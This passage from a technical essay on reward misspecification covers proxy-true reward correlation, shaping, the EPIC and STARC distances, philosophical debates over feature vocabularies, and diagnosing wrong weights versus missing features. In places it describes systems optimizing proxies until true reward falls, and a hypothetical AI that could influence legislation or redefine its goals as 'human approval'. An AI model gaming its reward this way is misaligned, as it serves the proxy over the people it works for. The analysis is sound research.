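Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a proxy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on those that the base policy rarely or never visits. In their traffic simulation, average speed and commute time are clearly related when the controlled cars drive much as people do. After the system optimizes average speed, the relationship breaks down and the true reward falls below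 that of the base policy.

Pan and colleagues measured the change by comparing each system early in training, when less than 1 percent was complete, with the same system at its highest proxy reward. At each point, they calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high. It was negative in only one of the four environments they tested, merging traffic with speed in place of commute time. A positive correlation is therefore weak reassurance. In the running example, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is still 0.22 when r is −0.9.

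*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a simple example in which a learned reward, used as a proxy, appears predictive in the training data, yet training on that reward lowers the share of acceptable answers.

Liu and colleagues derive a bound on how badly this can go, using a split of the same form. Scale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under a reference policy, with a correlation of ρ. The true reward is then

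T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Now consider a new policy with an average proxy reward of m. The first term contributes ρm to its true reward. The second is unknown, but Z can only have a very low average under the new policy if that policy's visits differ greatly from the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the difference and is zero when the visits are the same. The lowest possible average of Z is −√(χ² − m²), so the improvement in true reward is at least

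ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²).

With ρ = 0.9 and m = 1, the bound is about 0.03 when χ² is 5, so the new policy is at least slightly better than the reference policy. When χ² is 10, the bound is −0.41, and the new policy may be worse. If the new policy visits places the reference policy never visits, there is no bound.

Z is the part of the true reward that is not proportional to the proxy, so it includes both wrong weights and missing features. If the designer knows that the true reward is in the span of certain features, Z must be in that span too, which leaves fewer ways for the new policy to fail.

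### Comparing rewards without features

The correlation ρ can be computed from the two rewards and a distribution, without a feature list. The cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, another possible measure, changes with the choice of features. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With features x₁ and x₂, the proxy's weights are (1, 0) and the true reward's are (1, 1), so the cosine is 0.71. With p and q, the weights are (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the cosine is 0.89. If the features are the proxy and the true reward themselves, the cosine is 0.

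The raw cosine changes with the basis because it treats the features as uncorrelated and equal in scale. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variances of 1, then p has a variance of 1.25, q has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. With these values included, the two rewards have a covariance of 1 and variances of 1 and 2, so the corrected cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71 again. It is the same in every basis because it is the correlation between the rewards.

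Correlation has a different weakness in tasks with many steps, where two rewards can differ greatly at individual steps and still favor the same behavior. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station three meters away, and the designer adds a point for each meter it moves closer and deducts a point for each meter it moves away. If the robot goes straight there, it earns three extra points. If it first backs up one meter, it loses a point and then earns four on the way to the station, so it still ends up with three.

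This is an example of *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, here the negative of the distance to the station, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the discounted sum, each Φ(s′) term cancels the next step's −Φ(s) term. If the task continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The system's actions can't change that number, so the shaping term doesn't change the optimal behavior.

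On the feature test, progress is a spurious feature if the true reward depends only on reaching the station, but it is harmless. The exact form matters, because a bonus for each step forward with no deduction for stepping back would let the robot collect points by walking back and forth. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites an older result that any added term not of the shaping form changes the optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

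Shaping also limits what anyone can learn about the true reward from behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards can usually explain the same actions. One common model assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Under this model, adding a shaping term to a person's reward does not change the person's behavior. An analyst who infers the reward from someone's choices therefore cannot tell whether "progress" belongs on the reward's feature list.

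Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping terms. It first converts each reward into a standard form that is the same with or without them. It then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

Choosing which transitions to compare makes the result depend on a distribution again. EPIC's standard form averages over transitions between all pairs of states, including transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the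 example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance that works better when transitions are missing.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the environment's actual dynamics. Its family of distances ignores positive scaling, shaping, and how a reward is spread over an action's possible results. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in each is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these three ways, and the STARC distance is zero in exactly those cases.

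Requiring two rewards to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to share a best policy. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A system that can reach all three goes to A under either reward. If A becomes unreachable, a system following the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

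Measuring the size of the difference between the two rewards would not work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a reward by a large number can make this difference arbitrarily large without changing the ranking of policies. Conversely, a reward with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which ranks the policies in reverse.

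A small STARC distance also guarantees that following one reward instead of the other loses little return relative to the range of possible returns, while a large distance guarantees that the loss is large for some pair of policies. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared the original reward with several variants. The estimated distance to the shaped version was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a version with a second, less heavily weighted target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The order was as expected, but an analyst with only the first number might have mistaken a harmless shaping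 term for a serious error. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that calculating these distances can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward comparisons are supposed to avoid.

These distances cannot replace the labels, because they measure only the size of a disagreement, not its kind. The proxy x₁ and the true reward x₁ + x₂ are the same distance apart whether or not anyone measures x₂. To also find the kind of error, an analyst can convert every reward and feature to STARC's standard form before applying least squares. The conversion preserves weighted sums, so the split into weights and residual works as before. It also turns a pure shaping term into zero, so shaping affects neither part.

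## Deciding which feature list counts

The span test can be applied only after someone decides what the proxy's features are. The feature test depends even more on that decision, because its result can differ between lists that have the same span. An analyst who wants to call a reward misweighted outright, rather than relative to a particular list, therefore needs a reason to treat that list as the correct one.

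She might conclude that no feature list is privileged and that the label "misweighted" is an artifact of her notation. She might instead make the label relative to the designer, so that it describes what that particular person can measure and change. Or she might hold that some features are privileged, whoever does the analysis. Commute time would then be a real feature and x₁ − x₂/2 would not, and the misweighting would be a fact about the two rewards.

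Pan and colleagues do not commit to any of these views. In the closest long-running debate, philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the size of a scientific theory's error depends on the vocabulary used to describe it.

### What the designer can measure and change

The easiest feature list to defend is the one the designer works with, which contains the quantities she can measure and weight. Calling a reward misweighted rather than wrong-feature then means that she can turn it into the true reward by changing only the weights.

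A designer may be able to measure a quantity without being able to set its weight. Suppose a taxi company buys a driving system whose reward has two terms, travel time t and a discomfort score d = a + 2l, where a counts hard accelerations and l counts lane changes. The company can set the weights on t and d, but only the vendor can edit the formula for d. If the company's true reward is −t − a − l, no weights on t and d will produce it, because d always counts a lane change twice as heavily as a hard acceleration. Although both firms have the same sensors and the same two rewards, the company has a wrong-feature error, while the vendor has a misweighting that it can fix by changing the 2 to a 1.

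A label of this kind helps in planning a repair, but writers should state whose measurements it is based on, and as of what date. It is less useful for comparing failures across research groups, since a group that can measure more would report fewer wrong-feature errors on identical rewards. Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies themselves and calculated the true reward in every simulation, so they could measure commute time, political cost and everything else the true rewards contained. Judged by what they could measure, all nine of their proxies are misweighted. The label "ontological" fits only if we imagine a designer who lacks some of those measurements.

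The designer's means also determine the span of possible rewards more firmly than they determine the list of features. The company could have controls for t + d and t − d instead of t and d, and still produce the same rewards. But a correction that requires adjusting only one control when the controls are t and d may require adjusting both when they are t + d and t − d. Distinguishing an omitted feature from a spurious one within that span therefore requires a further reason to prefer one set of controls.

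### Quantities that vary independently

One possible reason to prefer one list over another is that its quantities can vary independently. The driver from the first section can have any combination of moving minutes and standing minutes, but standing time can never exceed total time. This favors the list with moving and standing time over the list with total and standing time.

The same reasoning applies to x₁ and x₂. If each can take any value from 0 to 3, the possible outcomes form a square with its sides along the axes. Plotted by their sum u and difference v, the outcomes form a diamond, so u can reach 6 only if v is 0. Apart from changing the units or order of the features, no change of basis keeps the outcomes in a box with sides along the axes. Independent variation therefore picks out one list, which the designer's means could not do.

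It does so only if the possible outcomes form a box to begin with. If x₁ and x₂ draw on a shared budget, so that x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 3, the outcomes form a triangle, and no change of basis turns a triangle into a rectangle. Many real tasks involve some budget of time, money or road space.

What can vary also depends on who is acting. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI system rewarded for enforcing the law. During training, the content of the law is fixed or changes for reasons outside the system's control, so "the law was enforced" can serve as one feature. For a system powerful enough to influence legislation, that feature splits into two, what the law requires and whether people comply, even though nobody has edited the reward.

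### Diminishing returns

So far, each extra unit of a feature has been worth as much as the one before. Now suppose that the true reward is

T = log x₁ + log x₂.

Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the reward, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.41. These gains are the same whatever x₂ is, so the reward is *additive*, meaning it is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

The reward log x₁ + log x₂ is additive in x₁ and x₂, but not in their sum u and difference v. Since x₁ = (u + v)/2 and x₂ = (u − v)/2, the reward becomes log((u² − v²)/4), and the effect of v depends on u. Raising v from 0 to 4 lowers the reward by 0.59 when u is 6 but by only 0.17 when u is 10. With diminishing returns, then, the form of the reward seems to be a reason to list the features as x₁ and x₂.

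The mathematics shows how far this extends. Let T = f(x₁) + g(x₂), where f and g are smooth. T is also a function of u plus a function of v only if its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. By the chain rule,

∂²T/∂u∂v = (f″(x₁) − g″(x₂))/4.

f″ depends only on x₁ and g″ only on x₂, so they can be equal everywhere only if both equal the same constant. That leaves parabolas with the same curvature and straight lines. For example, −x₁² − x₂² is also −u²/2 − v²/2. The straight lines are the weighted sums of the earlier sections, which is why those were so easy to rewrite.

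The result for other changes of basis is similar. If f and g are both curved and are not both parabolas, the reward stays additive only when the change affects just the features' units or order. If only one is curved, some other changes also keep the reward additive. For instance, log x₁ + x₂ equals (log x₁ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂), so it is additive in x₁ and x₁ + x₂ as well as in x₁ and x₂.

Once the coordinates are settled, the contribution of each is unique up to a constant. Suppose f(x₁) + g(x₂) = F(x₁) + G(x₂) for all values of x₁ and x₂. Then f(x₁) − F(x₁) = G(x₂) − g(x₂). The left side depends only on x₁ and the right side only on x₂, so both must be constant. The analyst can only move a constant from one term to the other.

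This argument needs more than a ranking of single outcomes. The product x₁x₂ ranks outcomes exactly as T does, and x₁x₂ = u²/4 − v²/4, which is additive in the sum and the difference. So if we know only which of two guaranteed outcomes a person prefers, we can describe her preferences additively in either set of coordinates. But the two functions can rank plans differently when rewards are added over time, as they are in reinforcement learning. Suppose one plan has products of 1 and then 9 in two steps, while another has 4 both times. Adding T across steps gives 2.20 for the first plan and 2.77 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Adding the products gives 10 and 8, so the first ranks higher.

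The sum log x₁ + log x₂ equals log(x₁x₂), so an analyst can list the product x₁x₂ as a single feature. If x₁ and x₂ are the length and width of a room, the product is the floor area, which most people looking for an apartment would treat as one quantity. The ratio x₁/x₂ gives the room's shape. If length and width can vary independently over all positive values, so can area and this ratio.

The labels then change as they did before. Suppose the proxy is log x₁. If the listed features are log x₁ and log x₂, the proxy omits log x₂. If they are instead the logs of the area and of the ratio x₁/x₂, which describes shape, the true reward is log area, and the proxy is half of log area plus half of log ratio. The same proxy then includes shape as a spurious feature.

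A defender of x₁ and x₂ who objected that log x₁ recodes one quantity, whereas x₁/x₂ mixes two, would be assuming that length and width are the quantities and area and shape the mixtures. We could equally start with area and shape and calculate length as the square root of their product. An analyst can use additivity to work out how to recode each coordinate, but only after she has decided how to divide an outcome into coordinates.

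Sometimes the data can't even show whether the rewards for two features should be added together. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI system that acts as both a police officer and a social worker. Some of its training examples involve a law to enforce but no survey of anyone's happiness, and others involve a survey but no law. The rewards in each group are clear, but they don't determine what the system should do when enforcing the law makes someone unhappy. Any formula that agrees with both groups fits the data equally well.

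### Miller's argument about closeness to truth

In 1974, the philosopher David Miller raised a similar problem for the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) presents it with an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A gets only the temperature wrong, B gets the temperature and rain wrong, and C gets everything wrong. If each mistake counts equally, A is closest to the truth.

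Now define two new words. The weather is *minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so both hot, rainy weather and cool, dry weather qualify. It is *arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The true weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the error counts change:

| Theory | In the original words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
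| B | Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| C | Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

A and C have traded places, although each theory describes the same weather as before. Each vocabulary looks compound from within the other. We would define "minnesotan" using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new vocabulary could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". Likewise, x₁ and x₂ can be defined in terms of their sum and difference, and vice versa.

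The resemblance can be stated precisely. If we write 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, a theory's entry for "minnesotan" is the sum of its entries for "hot" and "rainy", where 1 + 1 = 0 because two mistakes cancel out. Miller's redefinition is a change of basis in this arithmetic. Counting errors is like counting the features with non-zero weights, and a change of basis can alter both counts.

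Miller's argument is a more serious problem for comparing theories than its counterpart is for comparing rewards. A scientific realist who wants to say that science progresses through a series of false theories can't do so if the order of A, B and C depends on vocabulary. A designer comparing two proxies can train a system on each and see which system achieves more true reward, and the result doesn't depend on how the features are listed. She can therefore treat the labels "misweighted" and "wrong-feature" as artifacts of the feature list and still claim that one proxy is worse than the other.

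One reply to Miller is that "hot" and "rainy" pick out genuine properties, while "minnesotan" is a gerrymandered term that does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong leaves it to developed science to determine which properties are genuine, so our best guess is that they are the ones named by the basic terms of the best physical theory.

The objection is that this makes closeness to the truth very hard to estimate. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. In the original words, A must then be closer than B, since A is right about the rain, B is wrong, and they agree about everything else. But in the new words, B is closer if the weather is hot, rainy and windy, so we can't conclude that A is closer without knowing which words count. A realist can answer that evidence may also bear on which properties are genuine, perhaps by showing which ones enter into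 causal relations. A researcher could then give each candidate vocabulary a probability and average over them.

Physics is unlikely to settle which feature list counts. Commute time, political cost and the tilt of a coffee cup would not be basic terms in a physical theory, and neither would their sums and differences. Causal roles may be a better guide, since rain wets the road and nothing obvious responds to weather being "minnesotan" (hot if and only if rainy), but compound quantities can have causal roles too. For example, a bank balance is total deposits minus total withdrawals, and a negative balance can trigger an overdraft fee. A feature can also play an important causal role without mattering to the designer.

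Another reply, which the Encyclopedia traces to Pavel Tichý, is that the two vocabularies don't express the same propositions. In the original vocabulary, the truth and theory A differ in one respect, which makes them neighbors. Their supposed translations differ in three respects, so they are not neighbors. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbors, at least one of the translations must be wrong.

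The drawback is that theories built from different basic terms become hard to compare. For example, classical mechanics can start from mass and position or from mass and momentum, and physicists ordinarily regard the formulations as equivalent. The drawback is more serious for rewards. x₁ and u/2 + v/2 give every outcome the same score, so a system that receives only the scores can't respond differently to them. Treating them as different rewards would mean drawing a distinction that has no effect on training.

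The Encyclopedia also connects this reply to Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that genuine properties form *convex* regions, which contain everything that lies between any two of their members. "Minnesotan" is not convex in the original vocabulary, because it includes hot, rainy weather and cool, dry weather but not the hot, dry weather between them. But "rainy" has the same kind of gap in the new vocabulary. Convexity helps even less with measured quantities. A change of basis keeps straight lines straight, so a region that is convex in x₁ and x₂ is also convex in their sum and difference.

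### The concepts of the person whose values count

A true reward is about what somebody wants, which gives her own concepts a better claim than those of physics. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from such concepts. They write a person's evaluation of a course of events ξ as a weighted sum,

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ,

where λᵢ(ξ) is how strongly feature i is present and Rᵢ is how much she likes it. They call the function λ her *ontology*.

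In one of their examples, the person is a child named Alice, and children care about exactly four features of a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice's ratings of four stories with known features give four equations for her four weights, which come out as −2, 2, 1 and −1.

The four concepts come from the assumption about what children care about. Her ratings don't show that she uses these concepts, because a different list would give every story the same rating. Scariness has a weight of 1 and moral lessons a weight of −1, so we could replace them with their sum, with a weight of 0, and their difference, with a weight of 1.

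Lang and Forré point out that many sets of features can represent the same evaluation and the same feedback, including a trivial set whose only feature is "goodness". They prefer a model that is easier to know than the evaluation and that, once known, makes the evaluation easy to work out from feedback. "Goodness" fails the first condition because anyone who could measure it would already know the evaluation. Features like p and q also fail it when they can only be calculated from the true reward. But the conditions give no reason to choose scariness and moral lessons over their sum and difference, which are just as easy to know.

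Their main result on translation goes further and shows that an analyst can often do without the person's own list. Suppose another list has the values λ̂, perhaps the internal activations of a large neural network, and a matrix Ψ converts them into the person's features, so that λ = Ψλ̂. Then

λ · R = (Ψλ̂) · R = λ̂ · (ΨᵀR),

where Ψᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The weights ΨᵀR on the other list reproduce her evaluation exactly. Lang and Forré also require the matrix to translate what she believes about the events she observes, because her feedback depends on those beliefs. If such translations exist in both directions and neither list comes with extra restrictions on its weights, the feedback leaves the same questions open under both.

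For learning what someone wants, then, her feature list matters mainly through its span. The span can carry information about her, as another of their examples shows. A robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The hand and button can be arranged in 16 ways, and there are five actions, which makes 80 combinations. An evaluator who doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected needs only 11 features, one for each group of combinations she treats as equivalent.

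She watches from below, so she can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. With all 80 features, her feedback is consistent with adding a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, because the two cancel out in her evaluation of what she sees. The list of 11 features rules this out because its span excludes exactly the rewards that treat rotated or reflected scenes differently.

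How a person divides up possibilities may therefore be part of what she values. Someone who stopped counting calories years ago may still sort every menu into light and heavy dishes. She says calories no longer matter to her, yet the division affects what she orders, because she compares light dishes with heavy ones and never spicy dishes with mild ones. We could regard the division as a leftover that she should drop, or as something she still cares about, in which case she might have reason to revise what she says instead. If she still cares about it, a designer who replaces her categories with more convenient ones may lose part of the true reward without noticing.

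Her categories are still open to correction. Language, upbringing and peers influence how people categorize things, so she may use a distinction she would reject on reflection. She may also care about a feature she can't always detect. Lang and Forré give the example of a code reviewer who dislikes security vulnerabilities but misses one in the code she is reviewing. If she misses every vulnerability she is shown, her ratings are compatible with a reward that favors vulnerabilities. In their example, one program whose vulnerability she notices is enough to determine the weight.

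### How splitting a feature changes the weights people give

If a person's own list were the one that counts, we might hope to learn the weights by asking her. Decision analysts ask for weights using a *value tree*, which divides a broad goal into objectives and the objectives into measurable attributes. In theory, the level of detail shouldn't matter, so if a city splits "health" into "deaths" and "hospital stays", the two new weights should add up to the old one.

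*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people assigned weights in trees with three objectives and three to six attributes in total. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was split into more attributes. This happened with several ways of eliciting the weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the weights were inferred from judgments of whole alternatives. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an objective makes it more salient.

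*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a different explanation, in which people start by spreading the weight evenly across the attributes and then adjust too little. Suppose a resident values health, cost and convenience equally, so each should get a third of the weight. Her tree has three attributes for health and one each for cost and convenience. If all five appear side by side, an even spread gives health 60 percent. If she then moves only halfway toward her real values, she gives health about 47 percent.

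A later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an attribute can raise or lower its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they feel. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn against inferring an individual's bias from the average of a large group, because averages tend toward even weights. It is therefore safer to conclude that the tree's structure affects the weights than that everyone overweights whatever is described in detail.

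Even the range of a single attribute can distort the answers. In this field, a weight usually expresses the value of moving from the worst level under consideration to the best. If the range of commutes among the options widens from 20–40 minutes to 20–60, the weight on commuting should rise. If every minute matters equally, it should double relative to the other weights. von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights less than the theory requires.

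These results are a problem for anyone who treats the person's reported weights as the true reward. When the weights come from a questionnaire, a new feature list can change the true reward's scores as well as its description. Suppose the resident gives health 33 percent of the weight with a coarse tree and 47 percent with a detailed one, and the proxy gives it 40 percent. The proxy puts too much weight on health by the first answer and too little by the second. There is no algebraic way to tell which answer is right. Asking her to compare whole outcomes should help, since that method was less sensitive to the tree's structure, but Weber and colleagues found that it did not remove the effect.

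### When features come apart

Taking the feature list from a trained model still leaves the analyst with choices, even though nobody wrote the list. Lang and Forré propose putting the weights on a neural network's internal representation, and cite evidence that such networks represent many human concepts as weighted sums of their activations. They also mention sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations into features that people can interpret. The analyst has to choose between the activations and the interpretable features. If the final score is just a weighted sum of activations, she can also change the basis, as with any other list.

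Learned features can also stop applying outside the situations that produced them. *Reward splintering for AI design* argues that most descriptive labels stand for a bundle of correlated features. "Happiness", for example, covers a feeling, a smile, certain chemicals in the brain and a tendency to say "I am happy". *Model splintering* occurs when the features in such a bundle are no longer correlated. It is called *reward splintering* when the reward depends on the label.

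The post describes an AI system that learns from people who click "happy" or "disappointed" after an interaction. The system later starts to track smiles, which match the clicks almost perfectly. At this stage, its data doesn't show whether it was meant to increase smiles or "happy" clicks, but this hardly matters because increasing one also increases the other. It starts to matter when the system encounters people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random.

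Suppose that clicks and smiles always match in training. Within that data, a list containing only clicks has the same span as a list containing only smiles, so replacing one with the other only changes the basis. Once some people smile without clicking, the spans differ. If the true reward depends on smiles, the proxy based on clicks now has a wrong-feature error, although neither formula has changed. Anyone claiming that two lists are equivalent therefore has to specify the range of situations in which they are, and a system that gains new abilities can leave that range through its own actions.

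Features can also merge, which is the reverse of splintering. The system that acts as police officer and social worker in the earlier example might discover that its programmers approve of both happy people and enforced laws. It could then replace those two features with one, human approval, which also gives an answer when happiness and law enforcement conflict. An analyst using the old list would say that two rewards differ in their weights, but under the new list there might be no weights to compare.

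The post accepts the idea of natural joints but makes them depend on a purpose. Nationality is an important category for understanding history but a poor one for genetics, and the reverse is true of eye colour. This gives some support to the idea that some features are privileged, since a historian who ignored nationality would be making a mistake, but less to the idea that they are privileged regardless of who is asking.

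Choosing the features for a reward includes deciding what to protect. Researchers who study happiness might find it convenient to put people with severe memory loss in a separate category, because those people's experience lacks the usual continuity. In a description, this would be a choice about which terms are most useful, but in a reward for "true happiness", it would allow the system to sacrifice those people's happiness to its other goals.

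## Telling wrong weights from missing features in data

So far, the analyst has known the true reward. In practice, she usually has only judgments: a person rates some outcomes, chooses between them, or pushes a robot's arm out of the way. She can still tell wrong weights from missing features if she works in this order:

1. Fix the feature list. It should include everything that somebody already measures, even if the proxy ignores it. An analyst who adds features after seeing the judgments can make almost any list fit.
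2. Collect judgments on outcomes varied enough that no two features always rise and fall together.
3. Refit the weights, choosing those that best reproduce the judgments.
4. Inspect what stays unexplained. If only noise is left, the features were sufficient for these outcomes and the proxy's weights were wrong.
5. Look for outcomes that have identical features but get different judgments. If there are any, the list fails the information test.

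Steps 3 and 4 are the least-squares split from earlier, with a person's judgments in place of the true reward.

### Three patterns of ratings

Suppose the robot that carries coffee has two yes/no features. x₁ is 1 if it keeps the cup low, and x₂ is 1 if it finishes within ten seconds. The proxy gives each feature a weight of 1. The last three columns show ratings that three different people might give.

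| Movement | (x₁, x₂) | Proxy | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and slow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low and slow | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High and fast | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low and fast | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 for one movement, 0 for another |

Weights of 2 and 1 reproduce all of Ana's ratings, so for her the proxy is misweighted, and changing one weight fixes it. It gives a low, slow movement and a high, fast one the same score, although she prefers the low one.

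No weights on x₁ and x₂ reproduce Ben's ratings. The middle rows require weights of 2 and 1, which would give the last row a 3, but he gives it a 1. Perhaps he worries that a fast arm close to the table will knock something over. If the analyst also allows a constant, the best weighted sum is 0.5 + x₁, which is half a point too high for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and half a point too low for the other two. This pattern indicates an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Adding the product x₁x₂ gives 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which fits all four ratings. The list fails the span test but passes the information test, because the new formula needs no data from a new sensor.

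The weighted sum is also misleading about speed. Speed adds a point when the cup is high and subtracts one when it is low, but the weight on x₂ is zero, as if Ben didn't care how fast the arm moves.

Carla gives a 3 and a 0 to two movements that are both low and fast. The best single score for both, 1.5, is off by 1.5 for each. If her ratings are reliable, the list fails the information test and the designer has to measure something new. The ratings don't show what that is, so the analyst has to compare the two movements and might notice that the cup tipped in one of them.

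She would miss this if she averaged the ratings for each combination of features before fitting. Carla's last row would become 1.5, and a formula that includes an interaction with a weight of −1.5 would fit the four averages perfectly. With two yes/no features, a formula with a constant, two weights and an interaction can fit any four averages, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are sufficient.

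### Ruling out noise

Carla might be a careless rater. To find out, the analyst can ask her to rate the same movements several times, mixed in with others. The difference in her ratings is noise if each movement sometimes gets a 3 and sometimes a 0, but real if one nearly always gets a 3 and the other nearly always gets a 0.

Suppose Carla's repeated ratings of one movement have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between single ratings of two equally good movements then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so chance produces a gap of three points or more in about 3 percent of pairs. An analyst who checks 100 pairs should expect about three such gaps. If Carla rates each movement four times, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.7, and chance gaps of three points become very rare.

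Interactions take more data to estimate. The analyst estimates Ben's interaction by adding his ratings for (1, 1) and (0, 0) and subtracting the other two. With the same noise and one rating of each movement, this estimate has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of −2 could easily be chance. Sixteen ratings of each movement would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5.

The repeated ratings should come from the same person. If Carla always gives a movement a 3 and Ben always gives it a 0, neither is noisy, and they have different true rewards. Repetition also won't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time, such as missing a tipped cup because she always watches from behind.

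*Autorubric* (2026) refits a rubric's weights using real data from teaching assistants who graded students' answers to four questions. The data recorded which criteria each answer met and its total score, but not how many points each criterion was worth. Least squares recovered the points, which were mostly close to 1 or 2. These fitted weights explained more than 98 percent of the variance in the scores for three questions but only 54 percent for the fourth. One reason was that 13 students had received the full 9 points although the data marked every criterion as unmet. The assistants had graded these answers as a whole without going through the criteria.

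These answers had the same recorded features as an answer that met no criteria, which looks like Carla's case. But the rubric may not have been missing a feature, because the assistants recorded the features incorrectly. An analyst who finds answers with identical recorded features but different judgments should check the measurements before concluding that a feature is missing.

### Checks that need no refit

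An analyst can find some faults before anyone collects ratings. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. One check is for missing attributes, their word for features. The analyst lists the outcomes that matter and looks for each one in the reward. If a reward counts progress toward the destination but not the passengers' experience, it does not penalize harsh acceleration.

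Another check is for redundant attributes, which measure the same outcome twice. In their example, a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, and each penalty includes damage to the car. Let h be harm to others, d damage to the car in a collision, and w ordinary wear. The two penalties are then h + d and d + w, and their sum counts d twice. A designer who wants all three to count equally can't achieve this by reweighting the two penalties, because the weight on d is always the sum of the weights on h and w. As with the taxi company's discomfort score, whether the reward is misweighted or has the wrong features depends on whether the designer can weight h, d and w separately.

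Knox and colleagues also compare pairs of outcomes where people would agree on which is better. A car that stays parked, for example, is better than one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could make this comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. Such a result shows that a reward is wrong, but not whether the error is in its weights or its features.

Gambles can help measure a weight. If a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 1 for arriving and −9 for crashing, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages zero, the same as a car that stays parked. If people would accept only a much smaller risk, the crash penalty is too small relative to the value of arriving. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was designed for a racing game.

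Designers usually set weights by trial and error, which makes it harder to tell wrong weights from missing features. All eight of the research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights or attributes this way until the car drove acceptably. A weight tuned this way can make up for a missing feature. For example, a designer who sees that the car brakes and accelerates too hard might raise the penalty on fuel use until the ride is smooth. The car's behavior on the test roads would then not show that the reward omits comfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that work on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design.

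### Estimating confidence from a person's corrections

A robot that learns from people has to tell wrong weights from missing features while it works. Many methods assume that some weighting of the robot's features matches what the person wants, and estimate only that weighting. The method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) also estimates whether any weighting explains what the person did.

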